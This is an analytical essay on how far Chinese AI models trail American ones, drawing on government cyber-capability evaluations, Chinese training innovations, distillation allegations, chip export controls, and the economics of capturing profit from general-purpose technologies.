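DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on four of the nine tests. It did much worse than Opus on the first three tests in the table, which carry half the weight and do not appear in DeepSeek's own report. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably consider the two models equal.

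Outsiders cannot check all of these tests. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it, and it used a private version of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China. But developers cannot train their models on private test questions they have never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

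Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on its own hacking tasks, which provides a partial check on CAISI's estimate of eight months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 matched an American model five months older on short tasks. On a long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. CAISI's estimate is therefore at the high end but not implausible, at least for hacking.

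In November 2025, CAISI had found similarly uneven performance in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition but solved only 56% of a set of software problems, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027.

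In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on that of Epoch AI, a research organisation. scaling01 prefers the second figure. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short programming jobs and to tasks where the model works as an agent, so it comes closer to measuring everyday usefulness. Epoch's index, like CAISI's, adjusts for the difficulty of each test. On Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, K3 was still behind an American model seven months older.

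Moonshot's own results also need to be read with care. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, but 24 of the 35 involved images or agent work, and none involved hacking, biology or very long texts. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the overall lag at four months or more, and his best guess was six.

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

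The gap in test scores can shrink even if Chinese models are not catching up. If an American model stays 200 points ahead of a Chinese one on CAISI's scale, its odds of solving a given task stay roughly three times as high. On tasks that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one solves 76%, a gap of 26 percentage points. Once both have improved and the Chinese model solves 95%, the American one solves 98%, a gap of only 3 percentage points. The difference in ability is the same, but the tests have become too easy to measure it.

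K3 did less well on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 security flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that reached step 11 and had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

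### The position after Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from a huge body of text is trained on particular kinds of work. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

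*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of three American flagships at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. But *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave its score as 46 to 47, eleven or twelve points behind the leaders, without explaining the difference. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported a higher score for the older K3, presumably on an easier version of the index, so these scores are a poor guide to change over time.

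The best evidence from late 2026 again comes from Britain. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model had matched the American one, from June, on new simulated networks with better defences than the old ones. That is a lag of about four months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed one attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, too few attempts to show which is better. Neither could break into the hardest network, but two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models already had.

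| Chinese or open-weight models | Who measured | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
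| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | About 4 |

The first row is Epoch AI's long-run average, based on models released through December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This comparison is slightly different, but the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Together, these estimates suggest that the lag shrank from about seven months in 2025 to between four and six months by mid-2026, and has stayed about the same since. The main exception is CAISI, whose trend lines showed a steady eight-month lag up to April.

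The capability gap can widen even as the lag in months shrinks, because American models now improve faster. Mowshowitz calls the months "denser" than they used to be. If capability doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every four months, a follower only five months behind has about 42%.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures leave out unreleased models, and in 2026 American companies held theirs back for longer than usual. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got a similar model, Fable 5, only on 9 June. Dating that level of ability from its public release would therefore place it three and a half months too late.

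Government policy added to the delay. Fortune reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. scaling01 thinks such restrictions explain much of K3's apparent success, because American companies had probably finished stronger models that they could not yet sell. If so, part of the narrowing of the gap in the summer of 2026 came from American caution rather than Chinese progress.

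It is less clear how long Chinese companies hold back their models before release. American companies test more thoroughly for safety, and scaling01 guesses this could add a month to the true lag.

The lag also measures only how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A government may care more about how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which takes longer if the leader has just made a large jump. In July scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in late December 2026, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a 90% range from early November to late February. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before that range began and matched the newer Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. Those tests do not refute the forecast, which was for general ability, but they suggest that it was too pessimistic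 about China.

### What Chinese laboratories have invented

A follower could keep up by copying, inventing, or both. Patents provide little information about the newest models, so a better test of originality is which methods Chinese laboratories have published and who uses them.

DeepSeek's best-known contribution is its work on reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained it. The method relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. DeepSeek used a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

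The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward, *r*, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer then gets a score, known as its advantage:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one of four answers is correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

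Before GRPO, the usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, needed a second large model to predict how well the first would do. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of the model's answers, which saves memory and computing power. DeepSeek used GRPO, without human examples of reasoning, to raise an early version of R1's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. The French company Mistral used a modified GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, and Nvidia used GRPO for its Nemotron models.

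Another line of work reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A language model normally compares each new word with every earlier one, a step called attention, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a model with what it calls sparse attention. A small component first scores all the earlier words for relevance, and the main model then applies attention only to the 2,048 that score highest, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 words or word fragments. DeepSeek first trained the small component to imitate the model's ordinary attention, then trained the whole model to work with only the selected words. Scoring still takes more computation as texts get longer, but each comparison takes much less than in ordinary attention.

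Moonshot took a different approach, replacing most ordinary attention layers with linear attention. Ordinary attention stores data about every earlier word, which fills a chip's memory. Linear attention stores one summary of fixed size. For each new word, the model fades part of the summary, checks what the summary would have predicted, and corrects the error. Because a summary loses detail, a design that Moonshot published in October 2025 uses one ordinary layer for every three linear ones. Only a quarter of the layers then store data about every word, which cuts the memory needed for that data by up to 75%. Moonshot gives the same figure for K3, according to Cross.

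All of these methods draw on earlier work. GRPO modifies OpenAI's algorithm, American researchers were working on sparse attention by 2019, and Moonshot's summary builds on a technique from MIT and Nvidia. But American laboratories build on one another's work too, and companies that can choose any method would not adopt Chinese ones unless they worked. These methods fit a wider pattern in Chinese science, which is better at developing a line of research than at starting one. For example, OpenAI had already shown that the approach behind R1 could work, and DeepSeek worked out a way to do it and published its method.

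### How much comes from distillation?

American companies say that Chinese companies also copy more directly, through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers or has the stronger model grade its model's work. This is a normal technique within a company, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included internet addresses, account data and the form of the questions, some of which asked Claude to write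 out its reasoning step by step. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation when R1 was peer-reviewed at the journal *Nature* in 2025. It said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing text generated by those models, which is hard for any developer to avoid. That reply covers only R1, not the later conduct Anthropic described.

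DeepSeek's own experiments show how powerful distillation can be. It trained one copy of a medium-sized Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The first scored 47% on the mathematics competition and the second 73%. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, so the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot could make a real difference. Even 150,000 exchanges could help if DeepSeek chose them well.

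The timing is also suggestive, because scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite being developed with fewer chips. But scaling01 lists several other explanations. Following is easier than leading, developers can train their models for some of the index's tasks, and the comparison uses the two Chinese companies that happened to improve fastest.

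A company that distills a stronger model can copy only what that model will output, and American models refuse most requests for help with hacking. The Decoder suggests that this may be why K3 did so badly at attacking software. That is plausible, but three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of the same model, had caught up with Mythos 5 at hacking, even though Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Moonshot credits reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. If that is right, at least this improvement owed little to distillation.

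A rival also cannot learn from Claude's answers how to arrange the layers of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, or how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Distillation probably shortens the lag by an unknown amount, since it lets a follower skip part of the costly search for good training examples. It would not let China take the lead, because a company that distills a stronger model needs someone else to build that model first.

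### What export controls have done

Chinese companies would have reasons to economise even without American pressure, but the chip shortage has made economy a necessity. The United States has changed its rules repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designs the H800, with slower links between chips, to stay within the rules. |
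| October 2023 | Washington bans the H800 too. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
| April to August 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20, then allows them again in return for a share of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. |
| November 2026 | The administration moves to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. |

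The H200 decision was a large change because the chip has roughly six times the computing speed of the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny such sales and began reviewing each application. That month, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let the chips in, which suggests that China's government did not want its companies to depend on Nvidia again.

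Good evidence suggests that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. After the rule of November 2026, EconoTimes reported that limits on computing could push the next model from the Chinese company Z.ai into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. If that happens, the lag should start to grow in 2027.

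The shortage also pushed engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, whose links ran at less than half the speed of the version sold in America. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. They reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and the price of the chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro reduces computation by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, for each word.

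But Chinese models are not always more efficient. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's cost per task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million words and word fragments to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million. A model that uses less computing power per word can lose much of that saving if it needs more words to reach an answer.

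Supporters and opponents of the controls both cite the lag. It shrank while the controls were in force, as opponents point out, but this does not prove that the controls failed. Nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them, and the rules had gaps. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips, could rent newer ones abroad and could buy the H20 for much of the period. The lag also does not measure how much the controls limit the number of model copies and experiments that Chinese companies can run.

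The longer-term risk for Washington is that controls create a protected market for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers. The American rule of 2007 had a similar effect on other goods, since Chinese firms that lost access to imports raised their own research spending by about half. Selling the H200 reduces the pressure to develop Chinese alternatives but gives Chinese laboratories computing power they now lack. The choice depends partly on how long the contest is expected to last. Someone who expects the next two or three years to settle it will want to withhold chips, even if that makes Huawei stronger in the 2030s. Expecting a long rivalry gives more reason to keep Chinese companies buying American chips.

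## Who earns the profits from a general-purpose technology?

Inventing an important technology often doesn't pay, though both sides of the argument over chips tend to assume that building the best models does. In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, did the research behind the CAT scanner, which turns X-rays into cross-sections of the body. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, but lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Companies that entered later took over the market. The economist David Teece uses this example in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, to show that how profits are divided between inventors, imitators and suppliers has little to do with who deserves them.

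A general-purpose technology is even harder for its inventor to profit from than a single product like a scanner, because most of its value appears in industries that the inventor does not own.

### Why inventors and users wait for each other

A general-purpose technology helps the sectors that use it to invent things of their own. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg showed that this gives the technology's inventors and users more reason to invest when the other group does. For example, a better AI model makes it more worthwhile for a hospital to redesign its work around AI, and each hospital that does so makes it more worthwhile to improve the model. But the developer and the hospital each receive only part of the value that their improvements create, so both invest less than would be best for the two of them together.

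Suppose a developer can improve its model at a cost of 16, and a hospital chain can reorganise its work at a cost of 10. Neither step is worth anything without the other. Together they cost 26 and create 30 of value, so they are worth taking. But the two companies share that value equally through the price of the model, so the developer would spend 16 to receive 15. It leaves the model as it is, and the hospital chain has no reason to reorganise.

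The example can be extended to a bank that could also spend 10 on reorganising and get another 30 of value from the improved model, on the same terms. If the bank and the hospitals both reorganise, the developer spends 16 and receives 30, while each customer spends 10 and receives 15, so everyone gains. But if only the hospitals reorganise, the developer again expects 15, less than the 16 it would spend, so it doesn't improve the model and the hospitals lose their 10. The bank would run the same risk by going first.

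One large customer can break the deadlock. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) gives the example of the US Defense Department, whose early purchases of transistors and microprocessors gave their makers a reason to improve them before other industries were ready. He considers underinvestment in such technologies "a near certainty" without some kind of help.

The theory predicts that companies will spend less on AI than would be best for everyone. That is hard to reconcile with the $490 billion that American firms spent in 2025, by JPMorganChase's estimate, but even this much could be too little, since nobody knows what the best amount is. Fear of losing a race can also push companies to spend more than they expect to earn. The theory may describe the users of AI better than its developers, since a hospital that redesigns its work is not in such a race.

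### Ease of copying and complementary assets

Teece asks how easily others can copy an invention and who owns whatever else is needed to make money from it.

Some inventions are easy to protect, such as the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. Others are almost impossible to protect, such as the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. Know-how leaks more easily when people can write it down than when they have to demonstrate it in person. Patents work well for new drugs and simple mechanical inventions, but in most other fields competitors can design around them at modest cost.

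Know-how also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff, repair shops and software. Some of these depend on the invention more than others. Many manufacturers have the equipment for making running shoes, which is generic apart from the moulds for the soles. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops had no other purpose, so each depended on the other.

An inventor whose work is hard to copy has time to build or buy any missing complementary assets. When the work is easy to copy, competition passes most of the gain to customers if the complementary assets are generic. If one of those assets is scarce, its owner can demand most of the profit, even without having invented anything. Economists call such an asset a bottleneck, and a different asset can become the bottleneck as an industry develops.

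Profits also depend on timing. Before an industry settles on a standard design, an imitator can change the product and have its version become the standard. The British Comet entered airline service in 1952, about six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and Boeing's design became the standard. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained nothing especially advanced, but it set the standard for its industry.

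It is harder for an inventor to capture the profits from a technology with many uses, because no company owns the complementary assets of every industry. In 1959 Pilkington, a family-owned British glassmaker, introduced a way of making flat glass by floating it on molten metal. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%. Teece reports that Pilkington had strong patents but could not build plants all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenue. Suppose the old glass cost 100 to make and the new glass cost 25. If competition pushed the price down to 30, Pilkington would collect 1.80 in royalties, or about 2% of the 75 saved.

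AT&T charged even less for the transistor, which it licensed almost free of royalties. It was heavily regulated, and it also hoped that competition between its licensees would lower the price of the telephone equipment it bought in large quantities. AT&T gained something from licensing the transistor, but it earned nothing from the radios, computers and other products that its licensees and their customers went on to make.

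Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent his profits suing imitators and died poor. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have made money without enforcing the patent by buying land for growing cotton, because he knew before anyone else that cotton would become cheaper and the land more expensive. AI companies have begun to do something similar. In October 2025 OpenAI got the right to buy, for almost nothing, up to 160 million shares in the chip maker AMD as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

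Applied to AI, the two tests give roughly these results:

| | Can rivals copy their know-how? | Scarce assets they own | Prospects for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Yes, within months | Users, brands and usage data, in a few cases | Weak without their own route to customers |
| Chip makers | Only with great difficulty | Manufacturing skill, and software that customers already depend on | Strong while chips are scarce |
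| Cloud firms | Yes, in principle | Data centres, grid connections and business customers | Good, but costly to sustain |
| Firms that use AI | They can buy AI like anyone else | Their own customers, records and knowledge of a trade | Good if those assets are rare |

A firm in the last row keeps its gain only if its competitors cannot match it. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, clients will soon expect to pay less.

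### How much do innovators keep?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. His 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

Nobody can observe the value of every innovation, so Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits above the normal return on capital. When a business finds a cheaper way to make something, either its price falls and customers gain, or its price stays up and the business makes a larger profit. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as imitators arrived.

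An innovation that saves 1 a year for ever would be worth 1/0.09, or 11.1, if future savings are discounted at 9% a year. If the innovator initially keeps 0.07 of each year's saving and imitation erodes that share by 20% a year, the innovator's part is worth 0.07/(0.09 + 0.20), or 0.24, which is 2.2% of the total. If imitation eroded the share by only 5% a year, the innovator would earn 4.5% of the total, which is more but still small because the starting share is low.

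Nordhaus's 2% estimate is an average over the whole economy. It includes improvements that nobody could have charged for, such as better management or ideas from abroad, and it hides large differences between innovations such as a patented drug and a new way of stacking shelves. The data end before smartphones and before most of the growth of Google and Amazon. Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return, so an innovator that only recovers its costs counts as having kept nothing.

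This last point explains why other estimates look so different. Teece (2018), in *Enabling Technology, Social Returns to Innovation, and Antitrust*, puts society's returns at at least three times the innovator's, which could leave the innovator with up to a third. Suppose a research project costs 100, earns its company 120 and saves customers another 240. The company receives a third of the 360 in benefits, but after subtracting the cost, it makes 20 out of a net gain of 260, or about 8%.

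Two per cent of $1 trillion a year is $20 billion, so AI companies could still make a fortune even if, as the estimate suggests, most of the benefit goes to other people.

### The people who put inventions to use

In *The Venturesome Economy* (2008), the business scholar Amar Bhidé argued that a country can gain a great deal from inventions made elsewhere if it has many companies and consumers willing to try unproven products, a willingness he called "venturesome consumption". He reasoned that scientific breakthroughs and basic technologies cross borders easily, while the work of making them useful to a particular business mostly has to happen near the customer. He was responding to a fear, shared by many Americans at the time, that research in China and India threatened American prosperity.

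To benefit from a new stock-control system, for instance, a shop has to choose a supplier, retrain staff, change its ordering and risk a failure that leaves its shelves empty. Another shop might buy the same system and gain nothing. Bhidé saw the ability to put new technology to good use as an American strength, and much of the value of that ability stays in the country because services such as shops and hospitals face little foreign competition.

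His evidence came largely from American businesses backed by venture capital, which are unusually bold, and he wrote before governments began restricting so much technology. The argument assumes that the foreign invention is for sale, so it would not apply to a country that could not get it.

### Why the gains arrive late

Users need time as well as boldness, as the history of electricity illustrates. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reports that electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. They did not pass 50% until the 1920s.

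In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The larger benefit came from putting a motor on each machine, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. David found that this arrangement was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, when productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of American manufacturing.

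Factories were slow to electrify because it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked, according to a passage from David's 1990 study quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An owner with a sound steam-powered building had good reason to wait until it wore out.

*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and computing. Three cases cannot establish how long the lag will be for AI. It could be shorter, because software needs no new buildings and people can start using it in an afternoon. But David thought personal computers had spread quickly partly because they changed so little. They gave office workers better-looking documents without changing how the office was organised, and he found little sign that they had made groups of people more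 productive. Using a chatbot to polish emails also leaves the organisation of work unchanged, much as a factory could buy an electric motor and keep its old shafts.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. When a company reorganises around a new technology, it spends money on retraining, new procedures and software that does not work yet. This spending creates something valuable that national statistics mostly leave out. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and the company moves ten of them to redesigning its work with AI. Output falls to 90, and productivity appears to have dropped by 10%. Two years later the redesign is finished, all 100 are back at their old jobs, and they produce 115 units. Productivity now appears to have jumped by 28%, because the statistics never counted the redesign as an investment.

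Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this idea into a formula for the whole economy. Simplified to one kind of investment, it is

true productivity growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*g*I − *g*K).

*m* is the value of all the assets, visible and hidden, that come with one dollar of visible investment, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. *g*I is the growth rate of investment, and *g*K is the growth rate of the existing capital stock. Suppose true productivity growth is always 2% a year and *m* is 5, so every dollar spent on computers comes with four dollars of hidden investment. All the numbers in this example are invented.

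| Stage | *s* | *g*I | *g*K | Error | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rush to invest | 1% | 30% | 10% | +0.8 points | 1.2% |
| Investment slows | 3% | 5% | 10% | −0.6 points | 2.6% |
| Settled use | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 2.0% |

Early on, the economy puts more effort into hidden assets than it gets back from them, so measured growth is too low. Later, those assets produce ordinary goods, and measured growth is too high. A graph of the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

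Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate *m*. If investors value a company at far more than the replacement cost of its visible assets, they may be counting hidden assets too. An earlier study found that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. With this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017, mostly because of software.

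They also asked whether AI could explain why the American economy grew more slowly in the 2010s than before the financial crisis. The gap was worth about $107 billion in 2017, while companies' visible investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016. To explain the gap, each visible dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it. They thought this was possible for 2017 but that AI had been too small to explain the earlier years.

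The method treats a high share price as a sign of hidden assets, but it can also reflect monopoly power or investors' excitement. This weakness matters more now than it did then. The calculation would count a stock-market bubble in AI as a great deal of useful reorganisation. Slow productivity growth also does not prove that a boom is coming, since a technology that turns out to be disappointing produces the same figures in its early years.

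The delay affects who profits and when. Companies that sell equipment are paid at the start. Their customers spend years paying to reorganise before they benefit, and competition may then take away some or all of their gains.

### Prices, market shares and revenue in AI

AI prices have mostly fallen, as they do in a business where rivals can copy the product. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the much better GPT-5. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and $25 for Opus 4.5 six months later. Asia Society puts the price of the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 at about a tenth of that of the leading American ones. These prices are per token, however, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 show how much of the difference can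 disappear when a model needs more tokens to finish a job.

Customers also switch easily. According to Asia Society, the most-used model in Cursor, an American programming tool that lets people choose between models, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, were Chinese. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so its users are not typical of large companies. Its rankings also measure use, not income. A Chinese model with four times the use of an American one, at a tenth of the price, would bring in only 40% as much revenue.

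American firms build on Chinese models too. Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own advanced programming model, but it later emerged that the company had built it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's head, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. Asia Society counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models and over 180,000 variants built from them.

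This is close to what Bhidé described. Moonshot paid for most of the research behind Kimi, and Cursor sold a product based on the model to programmers it already served. Downloads are a poor measure of value, however, because a student's experiment counts as much as a bank's main system.

Giving a model away can make sense if the developer has something else to sell. Alibaba released Qwen openly to bring customers to its cloud business. Z.ai earns more than 60% of its revenue by installing models on its customers' computers, and MiniMax earns about 70% by selling access to its models abroad. Asia Society also reports that Alibaba is debating whether releasing models openly costs it too much revenue. American firms that depend on free Chinese models could therefore lose access to new versions for ordinary commercial reasons, though they would keep the versions they had already downloaded.

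Chip makers earn much larger profits than model developers. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion. OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, according to The Information, a technology news site. Cloud firms are in between. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $46 billion on sales of $129 billion in 2025, although much of that business is unrelated to AI.

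These accounts fit Teece's prediction that profits go to whoever controls the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence that model developers will never profit, because young companies in growing markets often spend money before they earn it. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Customers who could have used a cheaper model evidently thought the better one was worth paying for.

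How long customers keep paying high prices for a leading model depends on how soon a rival matches it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, then earns $1 billion a year after running costs until a rival releases an equally good model and forces the price down. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts a year, but loses half its investment if the lead lasts six months. It can raise prices, find more customers or develop the next model more cheaply, but it faces the same problem with every model. A developer with a four-to-six-month lead can earn a large income and may still not recover its development costs.

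### Could AI concentrate the profits after all?

Pioneers of important technologies sometimes keep their lead. Teece acknowledges that Intel, which invented the microprocessor, still had a leading position in the market more than 30 years later. AI could resemble the microprocessor more than float glass.

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A company that spends $5 billion on a model has to recover $10 from each of 500 million customers, while a rival that spends the same but has 50 million customers has to recover $100 from each. The larger company can charge less, attract still more customers and learn from how they use its products. Such returns to scale have produced near-monopolies in internet search. These returns are weaker where a free model is good enough, since its users pay nothing towards its development.

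A company can also own the bottleneck. Google designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres, trains its own models and reaches customers through its search engine and phones. Owning several links in the chain has an advantage that the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out. A monopolist that owns two parts customers need together earns more than two separate monopolists would, even though its customers pay less. For example, suppose a service needs both a chip and a model, sales equal 12 minus the total price, and supplying either part costs nothing. A company that owns both charges 6, sells 6 and earns 36. If separate monopolists own them, each does best by charging 4. The total price is then 8, so they sell 4 and earn 16 each, or 32 together.

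Custom chips could therefore move profit from Nvidia to companies such as Google, and perhaps to model developers that buy from both. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. But Google gets part of what Anthropic earns under that deal, and few developers can afford to design their own chips.

Automated research is the most serious challenge to the historical pattern, in which inventors of general-purpose technologies have had to share their profits because they could not run everyone else's business. Teece argues that an inventor has a weak bargaining position when it cannot credibly threaten to use the technology itself. A company with AI that could do the work of engineers, managers and sales staff could make that threat in many industries at once. It might stop selling its best model and sell drugs or software instead. Drugs would suit it particularly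 well because they are among the few products that patents protect reliably.

The same AI could shorten the J-curve by redesigning a customer's procedures and writing the software, which would spare the customer years of experiments by its own staff. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this worth taking seriously, but speeding up research on well-defined tasks is very different from running a hospital. Drug developers must also test a drug on patients and get regulatory approval, however quickly an AI finds the molecule.

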